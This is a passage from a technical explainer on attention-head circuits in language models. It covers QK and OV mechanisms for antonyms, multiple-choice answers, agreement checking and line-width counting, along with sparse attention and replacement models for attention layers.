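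If a head made only one comparison, its table of contributions would have rank one, and in a two-by-two table the product of the matched contributions would equal the product of the cross terms. In the worked example above, the cross terms are weak and these products are 1.5 and 0.03, so that head makes two comparisons. Kamath and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that the rank for "Mary Sue" is at least two, and they call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. The query-side bias also interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

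Induction can also match things other than words. Luger and colleagues describe a head in the same model that attends from "gleam", at the end of a verse line, to the line break after "dream". The top feature pair combines "-ea sound at line end" on the query side with "newline after an 'ee' sound" on the key side. The OV circuit then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words with their translations or "aunt" with "uncle". All of these heads match loosely in the QK circuit but copy literally.

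### The opposite of "petit"

In the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), the OV circuit also changes the meaning. The model answers "grand", and its attribution graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Kamath and colleagues had suspected that "opposite heads" carry these edges, and the head loadings suggest that a limited set of heads does.

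The important features in these heads' QK circuits include "opposite" features at the final position and "adjective" features at "petit". When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the French word for "large" became much less likely, and the model instead predicted "petit" and French near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

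This fits the separate roles of the QK and OV circuits. The OV circuit would turn "small" into "large" in any text, but "contraire" can control whether the head attends to "petit". When the "opposite" features are inhibited, heads that copy the word or its general meaning presumably determine the output.

Other models have heads like these too. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examines OV circuits in models of various sizes and designs, and finds heads that map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south". These mappings are evidence from the weights of what the heads write, and the French prompt helps explain what makes them attend.

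### Marking the right answer

For the question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues had guessed that the model copies "B" to the tokens of the option "1945", marks those tokens as the correct answer, and then attends to the mark from the final position to retrieve the letter. Using head loadings, they identified a fairly small set of heads. In the QK circuits of these heads, a "correct answer" feature on the key side interacts with a query-side feature that Luger and colleagues later described as active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The OV circuit copies the option's label.

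The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so the heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the context requires a choice.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, first alone and then while adding the same features to the tokens of option A or option C. They report that the results support the mechanism. This is a good test because it changes only which year the model treats as right and leaves the years themselves unchanged.

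How the model identifies 1945 as correct is still largely unknown. In the graph, the "correct answer" features appear to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the phrase in the question. Error nodes obscure the connections between these tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further.

Other researchers have found a similar division between choosing an answer and naming its letter. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) identifies "select-and-copy" heads in open models and scores each option by the match between queries and keys in those heads, because a model may encode the right answer but fail to produce its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) also treats the task as a two-stage computation that first selects the answer and then connects it to a symbol.

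#### A competing pair

A single question about one war is narrow evidence for a general mechanism. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied the same kind of heads on 129 two-option questions, in work they present as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer.

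The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, so the model had mostly not changed its estimate of which option was right. But the heads often attended to the wrong one. Besides the positive pair from ordinary questions, Goel and colleagues found a negative pair, in which a feature for refusing and redirecting on the query side interacts with features for harmful content on the key side and lowers the score. In a typical head of this kind, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 randomly chosen feature pairs. The refusal feature did not interact notably with the "correct answer" feature itself.

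Suppressing the refusal feature on the query side of some middle-layer heads restored most of the lost accuracy, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention. Suppressing the matching key-side feature on the correct option did not consistently restore it. Goel and colleagues consider it possible that the model assembles its assessment of harm over many layers, and they also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they could not explain. An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give, which fits their description of the attention scores as muddled better than it fits a model that reliably picks the wrong answer.

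#### When the options come first

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* objects that if a prompt lists the options before the question, nothing at an option's tokens can mark it as correct, because a token's vector can contain information only from that token and earlier ones. The same holds for the first option in a question like "which of these hands would win at rock-paper-scissors?", because whether it wins depends on the second option.

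Models can nonetheless answer prompts that put the options first. On a set of easy science questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct was right 98.6% of the time with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. For three combinations of a Llama 3 model and a question type, the post then lists the top heads that together account for 80% of the direct effect on the right letter in each format. The lists for the two formats were nearly identical. The author infers that the models use much the same mechanism for both, and that this mechanism can't be a "correct answer" feature.

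The objection is right that a mark on the option can't be the only mechanism, but its inference from the shared heads is weaker. A head's direct effect measures what its OV circuit writes to the output, and a head can write the same label for different reasons. It might attend to a "correct answer" feature in one format and match the content of the options against the question in the other. The post acknowledges that the two mechanisms could share heads, and that its analysis couldn't tell them apart if they did. QK attributions on both formats in the same model would show whether the heads attend for different reasons.

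Luger and colleagues' findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku make shared heads plausible. They examined one of the answer-selection heads on ordinary text, and none of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Its OV circuit always copied content stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit matched some feature that marks content as relevant with a feature indicating that the model is about to produce that content. This happened, for example, when the model classified a text's sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers.

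The features involved were different each time. The query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Many of the key-side features are nearly perpendicular to each other in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. A rotation would have kept them perpendicular, whereas this map has to discard the differences between kinds of relevance so that one query can match any of them.

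Luger and colleagues lean toward thinking that the head has a single, general behavior, but they have checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text. Attributions for individual examples can also miss a rule entirely. Another head attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front of them, and the attributions pair features for exactly those tokens. They give no sign of a limit on the years, but when Luger and colleagues tried all the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

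### Agreement and conflict

When told to answer yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Yes" if asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" if asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

The answer "Yes" traced back to a "correct answer" feature and from there to a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" traced back to a feature for false statements about equalities and then to one for discordant statements. In both prompts, these features received strong input from general noun features and some banana features on the token "banana". These inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite results.

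The two prompts differed in which heads carried the edges. Kamath and colleagues call those in the yellow prompt concordance heads and those in the red prompt discordance heads.

| | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" (query) with "banana" (key) | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| "Red" (query) with "banana" (key) | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| What the OV circuit writes | "Plausible properties" | "Discordant statements" |

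An attribution graph with frozen attention can't show this mechanism, however good its features are, because both sets of heads read roughly the same content at "banana" and the verdict depends on which set attends there. Most of the information here is in which heads attend, whereas it is usually in the content that a head copies.

Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the yellow prompt, but only in the query-side input of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even when the intervention was moderate. Scaling the output of just one head of either kind also reversed the answer.

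Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear conflict is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from its size alone. The difference could also have a simpler cause, such as discordance heads writing more strongly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

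#### Checking a sum without adding

The same heads help to check arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. At the token "23", the concordance heads attend more to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads attend more to that number when the sum is wrong.

In the QK circuits, a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacts with "5" or "6" on the key side. The pair with "5" raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, and the pair with "6" does the reverse. The model appears to recognize that going from 18 to 23 is a step of 5 and then to check whether the second number agrees. Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that it first computes 23 or 24 and compares the result with the stated answer. The apparent method is quite unlike the lookup features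 that produced the answer to 36 + 59. For the arithmetic prompts they report attention patterns and attributions but no steering, so the evidence is weaker than for the banana example.

Kamath and colleagues also cite recent work on open models that used a different method and found consistency heads in early and middle layers. That work likewise found separate mechanisms for checking a sum and computing it. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, as expected if concordance heads attend when the two positions share a property and discordance heads attend when they don't. It is still unclear which properties the heads can check, and exactly what their OV circuits read at the attended token to write a verdict.

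#### The odd one out

Luger and colleagues found another head that attends more to mismatches. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a particular country when only four of them are. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four.

They traced this to the geometry of the QK circuit. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the query matrix is applied to the country and the key matrix to the city, with the averages subtracted, the similarity is −0.47. For cities in other countries, it is about zero. The sign can change because the country and the city go through different matrices. If both matrices had applied the same rotation, the similarity would have stayed at 0.17.

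On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to recognize from the words alone. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". The top pair in the QK attributions was an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side. The Zambia features were at "a" because an earlier head had attended from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written them at "a". This is key composition, as in induction. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with other African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

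### Tracing attention in open models

The detailed cases all come from one commercial model, and outsiders can't repeat the steering tests on it. Luger and colleagues have released their tool's interface with a demonstration on all heads of the open model Gemma 3 1B, but others have to build the part that computes attributions for new texts.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents an extension of attribution graphs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. The team replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse features, so attention has its own nodes in the graph. For each attention node, the page lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention, and the individual features with the largest total contribution across all their pairs.

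Each replacement attention feature writes along a single direction. Luger and colleagues see this as a drawback because a head that copies any word it attends to needs many output directions, so the dictionary has to split that one behavior into many features. The features' QK circuits still compare queries and keys along many directions at once, so they are as hard to interpret as those of ordinary heads.

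## Breaking lines at a fixed width: heads that rotate a count

Labels such as "name of aunt/uncle" or "correct answer" suit features that are either present or absent. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which attention heads instead compare two quantities. Many training documents, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, start a new line before the current one exceeds a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. None of these is given in the input, because the model receives tokens as index numbers that don't reveal their length.

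One prompt wraps its text at 50 characters, and its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine with the space before it and bring the line to 51, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it. In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

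### The count as a curve

After layer 1, a linear regression on the residual stream predicts the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. Despite this good linear fit, Gurnee and colleagues found that the layer 2 vectors, averaged for each count from 1 to 150, follow a twisting curve rather than a single direction. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix.

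Ten features from a crosscoder dictionary cover this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. The ranges overlap, so two or three features are active at most counts, and their relative strengths encode the values in between. A curve rebuilt from these ten features alone follows the averages closely, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction. Probes trained to identify the exact count still had a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

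To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its subspace from the stream at one early layer. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, this had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt by replacing a vector h with

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average vector for a count of c. They made this change in three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the previous token to match. The part of the edit within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

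### Why not a number line?

Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A number line would take only one, but neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise. That would make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1, and normalization would remove most of that difference.

A number line also doesn't work for the comparison. If the count i and the width k were on number lines, the attention score would be i × k, apart from constants, so it would never peak near the edge. A count of 45 on a 50-character line would score 2,250, while a count of 100 on a 150-character line would score 15,000, even though it has room for 50 more characters rather than 5.

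On a curve, all counts can have vectors of similar length, with neighbours similar and distant counts different. Fitting the curve into a few dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Suppose a position at angle θ on a circle has the five coordinates

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5.

The dot product of two positions an angle Δ apart is (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5. It is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.2 at 60, −0.2 at 90 and 120, and 0.2 again at 180. The similarity becomes negative and then positive again, although the positions themselves do not require this. This pattern is called ringing, and it also appears in the average vectors, probes and feature decoders for the count in Haiku. Like interference weights, it comes from having too few dimensions.

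### From word lengths to a count

The token embeddings reflect each token's length, and attention turns these lengths into a count. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

For about the first four tokens of a line, one layer 0 head attends to the last line break and promotes counts of 5 to 20. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over several recent tokens. It then promotes a count of about 40, the total for eight tokens of average length, and lowers that count if the tokens it attends to are short or raises it if they are long. Other heads do the same at different distances from the line break.

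The output of each layer 0 head lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. A head's output is a weighted average of linearly transformed inputs, so a single head can create little curvature that its inputs lack. The heads in layer 1 read the first estimate of the count and refine it.

This account suggested a way to disrupt the model's line breaking. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model became worse at predicting the line break. They also tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but sequences that drew more of the heads' attention away from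 the previous line break tended to lower the new break's probability more.

### Rotating the count to meet the width

A separate family of features represents a line's width at the line-break token that ends it. The current count is available at the current token. *Boundary heads* compare the two by forming a query from the count and a key from the width.

QK attributions gave the first hint of this, pairing a feature for a current count of 35–50 characters with one for a previous line of 40–60. Gurnee and colleagues then trained probes for every count and every width, and multiplied the count probes by a boundary head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix. In the residual stream, each count's probe is most similar to the probe for the same width, but the cosine is only about 0.25. After multiplication, the highest cosines are close to 1, and each count matches a slightly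 larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

Suppose numbers lie on a circle and each character is worth 6 degrees, so that the number n is at (cos 6n°, sin 6n°). A width of 50 is then at 300 degrees. The query matrix rotates the count forward by 30 degrees, or five characters, and the key matrix leaves the width where it is.

| Characters left | Count | Angle of the count | After rotation | Dot product with the width |
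|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 180° | 210° | cos 90° = 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 240° | 270° | cos 30° ≈ 0.87 |
| 5 | 45 | 270° | 300° | cos 0° = 1 |

The head therefore attends to the line break most strongly when five characters are left. For any count i and width k, the dot product is cos(6°(k − i − 5)). This depends only on k − i, so the same head also works for a width of 80, where the score peaks at a count of 75.

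A single circle repeats every 60 characters, so 65 characters left would look the same as 5. Extra dimensions solve this by adding circles that turn at different speeds. A shift of five characters rotates each circle by a different angle, and one fixed matrix can perform all these rotations. Gurnee and colleagues show that such a matrix exists for a curve built entirely from these waves, but not for every curve of this kind. The curve in Haiku comes close to being built from waves, since a set of waves explains at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. It doesn't match exactly because it represents larger counts more coarsely.

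Unlike the rotation in the Clock account of addition, this one is always by the same offset. The formula for comparing two angles,

cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y,

still contains products of the two quantities' coordinates, but an attention score consists of exactly such products. The QK circuit can therefore do the comparison itself, without an MLP.

#### What the head rotates

The rotation affects only the head's queries and keys, which never enter the residual stream. The count and the width keep their directions in the stream, where other heads can read them. The rotation also involves only the few dimensions that represent these two quantities, whereas the rotation Oskin measured between layers involves the whole stream.

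The attention score depends on how the two curves lie relative to each other, so rotating the count forward gives the same score as rotating the width backward. Besides rotating, the head's matrices must align two curves that are only weakly aligned in the residual stream and filter out everything else in the vectors. Cosines near 1 show that the directions match after this step, but the head may still change lengths along the curve.

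### Several heads with different offsets

In the circle example, the dot product is 0.87 both with no characters left and with ten left, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Haiku's boundary heads have the same ambiguity. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. The model resolves this by using sets of about three heads, each with a different offset, at several layers.

Suppose a second head in the example has an offset of 15 characters. With no characters left, the first head's score is 0.87 and the second's is 0. With ten left, both scores are 0.87. If the heads write along different directions, later layers can distinguish the two cases.

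Haiku's heads combine in much the same way. In the space that represents the characters left, each head's output lies almost on a line, as we would expect if its OV circuit writes roughly the same vector and the attention weight scales it. One head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters left and again between 15 and 20, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Their outputs sum to a curve along which the counts are evenly spaced. This space covers counts below 40, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

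As before, removing these two dimensions had a large effect only before line breaks. Replacing the average vector for the true number of characters left with the vector for a different number changed how strongly the model predicted a line break after "called".

The heads produce the number of characters left through how strongly they attend, and neither position stores it beforehand. The answer about the banana's color similarly depended on which heads attended.

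### Does the next word fit?

About 90% of the way through the network, the stream represents both the characters left and the length of the next token, in nearly perpendicular subspaces, which makes it easy to decide whether to break the line. If r characters left appear as r·e₁ and a token of length n as n·e₂, the dot product of their sum with e₁ − e₂ is r − n. With 8 characters left, " aluminum" (9 characters including its space) gives 8 − 9 = −1, so the line should break, while " tin" gives 8 − 4 = 4, so the word fits. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the stream would hold only their total, and 8 left with 9 needed would look the same as 9 left with 8 needed.

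The real subspaces are slightly curved, but a flat boundary still separates the averages for words that fit from those for words that don't. On individual tokens, a boundary in three dimensions had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position before a line break ranks above a randomly chosen position elsewhere 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

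In the attribution graph, a "say aluminum" feature and a boundary feature activate a feature that promotes the line break and suppresses "aluminum". Other features suppress the break when the word barely fits. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model handles multi-token words, or how it infers a single line width when earlier lines differ in length.

### Ten features or one curve

The features and the curve describe the same computation. In terms of features, a boundary head is a table of weights between count features and width features, like the tables of feature pairs in QK attributions. In terms of the curve, it is a shift by a few characters. The table is correct, but it has many entries and doesn't show that they all follow from one shift. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of interpreting it a "complexity tax".

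The curve is simpler, but finding it requires knowing which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried using only probes and interventions to understand the task, and made little progress. Until they looked at the features, they had not thought to separate the count from the width, or expected to find the width only at line breaks. The curve of averages also hides some details. For example, three features are active over much the same range of counts, but one is more active on wide lines and another at positions near the edge.

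It is unclear how often a dictionary divides a curve this neatly. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined curved representations of years, temperatures, colors and days of the week. Reconstructing these shapes took many more features than the shapes had dimensions, and the features overlapped in irregular ways. Comparing decoder vectors did not show which features belonged to the same shape, but checking which were active together worked much better. The neat set of ten features may therefore depend partly on this particular quantity and dictionary.

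Curves also affect steering, because a straight line between opposite points on a circle passes through the center, which represents no value. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight and curved paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer smoothly from one day to the next, while moving in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Replacing one average vector with another, as Gurnee and colleagues did, avoids the problem because both averages lie on the curve.

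### Counting in other models

The count itself appears in several open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.868 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.791 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.363 in GPT-2. The probe never worked best in the first two layers, whereas the count in Haiku is already clear by then. In Llama, three components at layer 5 captured 97.1% of the variance between the averages. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also describes a helix-like curve at that layer.

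Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7% for the much larger GPT-2 XL, so size alone doesn't explain which models can do the task. T-Tech suspects that training data makes the difference. Because T-Tech wrapped all its text at 150 characters, the count and the room left always added up to about 150, so its probes can't show which of the two a model represents. The study also did not look for boundary heads.

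Evidence that other quantities work the same way is mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table positions and the size of numbers in three open models. For bracket depth and table columns, more than 90% of the variance between the averages lay along one component, which is closer to a straight line than to Haiku's six-dimensional curve. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 differed.

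Bassi and Tomar also gave each head a "twist score", which is one minus the correlation between the distances among the averages in the stream and the distances among them after the query matrix is applied. Heads in Qwen3-4B scored up to 0.80 for indentation, compared with at most 0.33 in the two Gemma models. But a head that rotated the count as in the circle example would leave all distances unchanged and score zero. The score measures distortion and leaves out the keys, so it can't confirm or rule out a boundary head.

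The closest match is in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), which shares two authors with the line-breaking study. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words that ended in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 attend to the "-word" in "10-word". One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end, and their combined output is largest just before the target length. The three heads share one set of keys, so the differences in where they attend must come from their query matrices.

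The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a text contains several random strings of equal length, the model predicts that the next one will end after the same number of characters, and it stores that length at the mark that closes each string. In prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the vectors at the closing marks with ones from prompts with strings of 10 to 24. The model then usually predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length.

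In these prompts, the keys for the target length and the queries for the current position lie on similar curves, and each key is most similar to the queries from the matching position. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads active in ordinary text, near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles and in the layout of plain-text tables.

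## Completing an antonym in a model with sparse attention

Ordinary models spread even simple attention tasks over many heads, which makes these tasks hard to trace. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Florent Draye, Anson Lei and colleagues address this by training an existing model further until each head connects very few positions. They then trace how the resulting model completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small".

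### Switching connections off

An ordinary softmax gives every available position some weight, so a little information can always flow between any two of them. A penalty on the weights would make many of them tiny but not zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues therefore add a gate to each pair of positions. If q_t is the query at position t and k_s is the key at position s, the gate g(t,s) is 1 with probability

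P(t,s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−q_t · k_s)),

and 0 otherwise. The head's output becomes

head(t) = Σ g(t,s) A(t,s) · W_O W_V x_s, summed over all positions s up to t.

Suppose a head of width 64 compares a query with three keys, and the dot products are 4, 0 and −4. The gates open with probabilities of 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02, so the expected number of connections is 1.5. The softmax divides the same dot products by 8 and gives weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If only the first gate opens, the head passes on 0.51 times the first position's content and nothing from the other two.

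The head does not rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, so it can also close every gate and write nothing. An ordinary head's attention weights must sum to 1, which is why idle induction heads attend to the first token. In the sparse version of GPT-2, attention to the start of the text drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onward.

Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a limit τ:

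minimize Σ P(t,s) over all layers, heads and pairs, subject to loss ≤ τ.

In practice, training adjusts the model's weights to minimize Σ P(t,s) + λ(loss − τ). λ rises while the loss is above the limit τ and falls while it is below, so the pressure toward sparsity grows until the model's predictions begin to get worse. Researchers therefore don't have to choose the number of connections in advance. Methods that keep a fixed number per position would keep too many even if that number were one, because the sparse GPT-2 uses far fewer than one per position on average.

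The researchers applied this to GPT-2 small with texts of 64 tokens, and to OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with texts of 512 tokens. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. A 64-token text has 2,080 pairs of a position with itself or an earlier one, so if the percentage refers to these pairs, each head in GPT-2 keeps about five connections on average for the whole text.

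The sparse models have nearly the same loss as the originals, although the abstract claims that the loss is unchanged. The limit on loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25, so perplexity could be about 2% and 4% higher, respectively. In a preliminary experiment with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with about 0.4% of its connections retrieved facts hidden in the text as accurately as a densely connected version.

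### From "large" to "small"

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on the sparse GPT-2 and the ordinary one to build attribution graphs. For the antonym prompt, the sparse model's graph had 459 features before pruning and 82 after. Most of these 82 belong to four groups: features for opposition at "opposite", features for size at "large", features for quoted text at the last position, and a few features that promote "small", grouped with its logit. The size features have direct edges to the logit of "small".

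To find the heads behind such an edge, they calculate its weight twice, once with all paths and once without those through a given head. The difference is that head's share of the weight. Unlike the head loadings of Kamath and colleagues, this method works for edges that span many layers. It is also faster in the sparse model, taking minutes instead of hours for one graph, because a closed gate's share is exactly zero.

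| | Ordinary GPT-2 | Sparse GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that carry 80% of the influence of "large" on "small" | More than 40 | 5 |
| Heads that account for 90% of the model's preference when it copies a letter from a repeated string | 61 | 9 |

All five heads are in late layers. They read from the position of "large" and write to the last position. They work in parallel, so there is no chain of heads to follow. Their OV circuits turn the representation of "large" into one that promotes "small".

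The researchers then calculated which features affect the five heads' queries and keys. The queries depend mainly on the features for quoted text. The keys depend on the size features and the features for opposition. Some of the opposition features are active at the earlier word "opposite", so an earlier head must carry them to "large" before they can influence the key there. This is key composition, which also occurs in induction.

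The researchers consider this consistent with the opposite heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in that model the "opposite" features acted through the query at the final position. In GPT-2, the heads seem to attend to a word that the model has already marked as the one to reverse, which is closer to how Haiku finds a marked answer in a multiple-choice question. The prompts and models differ, so both accounts may be right. The Haiku account has better support because it includes a steering test, while the GPT-2 account relies on influences calculated within the graph.

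The antonym is also a favorable example. Across ten graphs from several tasks, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer connections than the ordinary model to account for 90% of an edge. Draye and colleagues plan to adopt the approach in CLT-Forge.

### One function in several heads

Attention superposition may be one reason a task involves many heads. In this hypothesis, a model has more attention functions than heads, so it spreads a function over several heads and gives each head a part in several functions, much as it stores more features than the residual stream has dimensions.

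Suppose a function should copy a feature from token A only. Head one gives A a weight of 0.6, an unrelated token B 0.3 and the start of the text 0.1. Head two gives them 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The feature is active at A and B but not at the start. If the two heads write it in opposite directions, the copies from B cancel, leaving 0.6 of the feature from A. Together the heads copy the feature only from A, although neither head's attention pattern shows this.

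A toy model on the Transformer Circuits Thread had five known attention functions but only two heads, and training led the functions to share the heads in a regular geometric pattern. This superposition appeared when the OV circuit was sparse, but tended not to appear when it was dense.

Some of the evidence from language models comes from single heads that do several jobs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also help to complete acronyms and copy words. The other part of the idea, that one function is spread across several heads, is harder to test because nobody has a list of a language model's true functions. Researchers have to train a substitute for the attention layer and see how its units relate to the original heads.

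### Substitutes for an attention layer

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe such a substitute, the multi-token transcoder, in notes that they present as preliminary. An encoder computes a feature's strength a_f(s) at each source position. The feature then moves to other positions through its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

z_f(t) = Σ_s (Σ_h w_f,h A_h(t,s)) a_f(s).

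The substitute's output at t is the sum of z_f(t) d_f over all features, where d_f is the direction that feature f writes. The weights w_f,h are fixed after training and show which heads the feature uses. In the example with tokens A and B, the weights would be 1 and −1.

When the researchers allowed each feature only one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A feature that can combine heads has more freedom, so it should fit better whether or not the model uses superposition. It is more telling that the restricted features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection.

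One feature in the unrestricted version tracked sentiment in a passage that turned from negative to positive. It wrote along its direction with a positive sign before the turn and a negative sign after it. Another attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Groups of features shared nearly the same mixture of heads and differed only in what they copied. These groups ranged smoothly in size, with no division between heads that copy a single piece of information and heads that copy nearly everything.

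Functions may also extend over several layers. The researchers trained one autoencoder jointly on the value vectors of heads in layers 4 and 10, and a separate autoencoder for each layer. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features. A substitute that covers only one layer would split such a function in two.

#### Thousands of narrow heads

Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns its own. He and colleagues give each new head a single number to carry:

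z_h(t) = Σ_s A_h(t,s) (w_h · x_s), and output(t) = Σ z_h(t) o_h, summed over the K heads with the largest z_h(t).

Each head reads along one direction w_h and writes along one direction o_h, like the head in the four-dimensional example. Training minimizes the squared difference between the heads' combined output and the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 heads replace the original 12 in each layer, and 64 are active at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 heads replace the original 32 in each layer, and 128 are active.

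Groups of 64 or 128 new heads share one QK circuit, so the heads are not fully independent. Such a group resembles an ordinary head whose value coordinates switch on and off separately. Giving each head its own narrow QK circuit made the substitute much worse. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble reproducing attention patterns from matches along single directions. Both results suggest that heads compare queries and keys along many directions at once, as the QK attributions for "Aunt Mary" also indicated.

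The substitute leaves about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained and has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces. Most of its heads are never or hardly ever active. In an automated test of how well a language model could describe each unit, Lorsa heads did about as well as autoencoder features, scoring higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and tying in the other 15.

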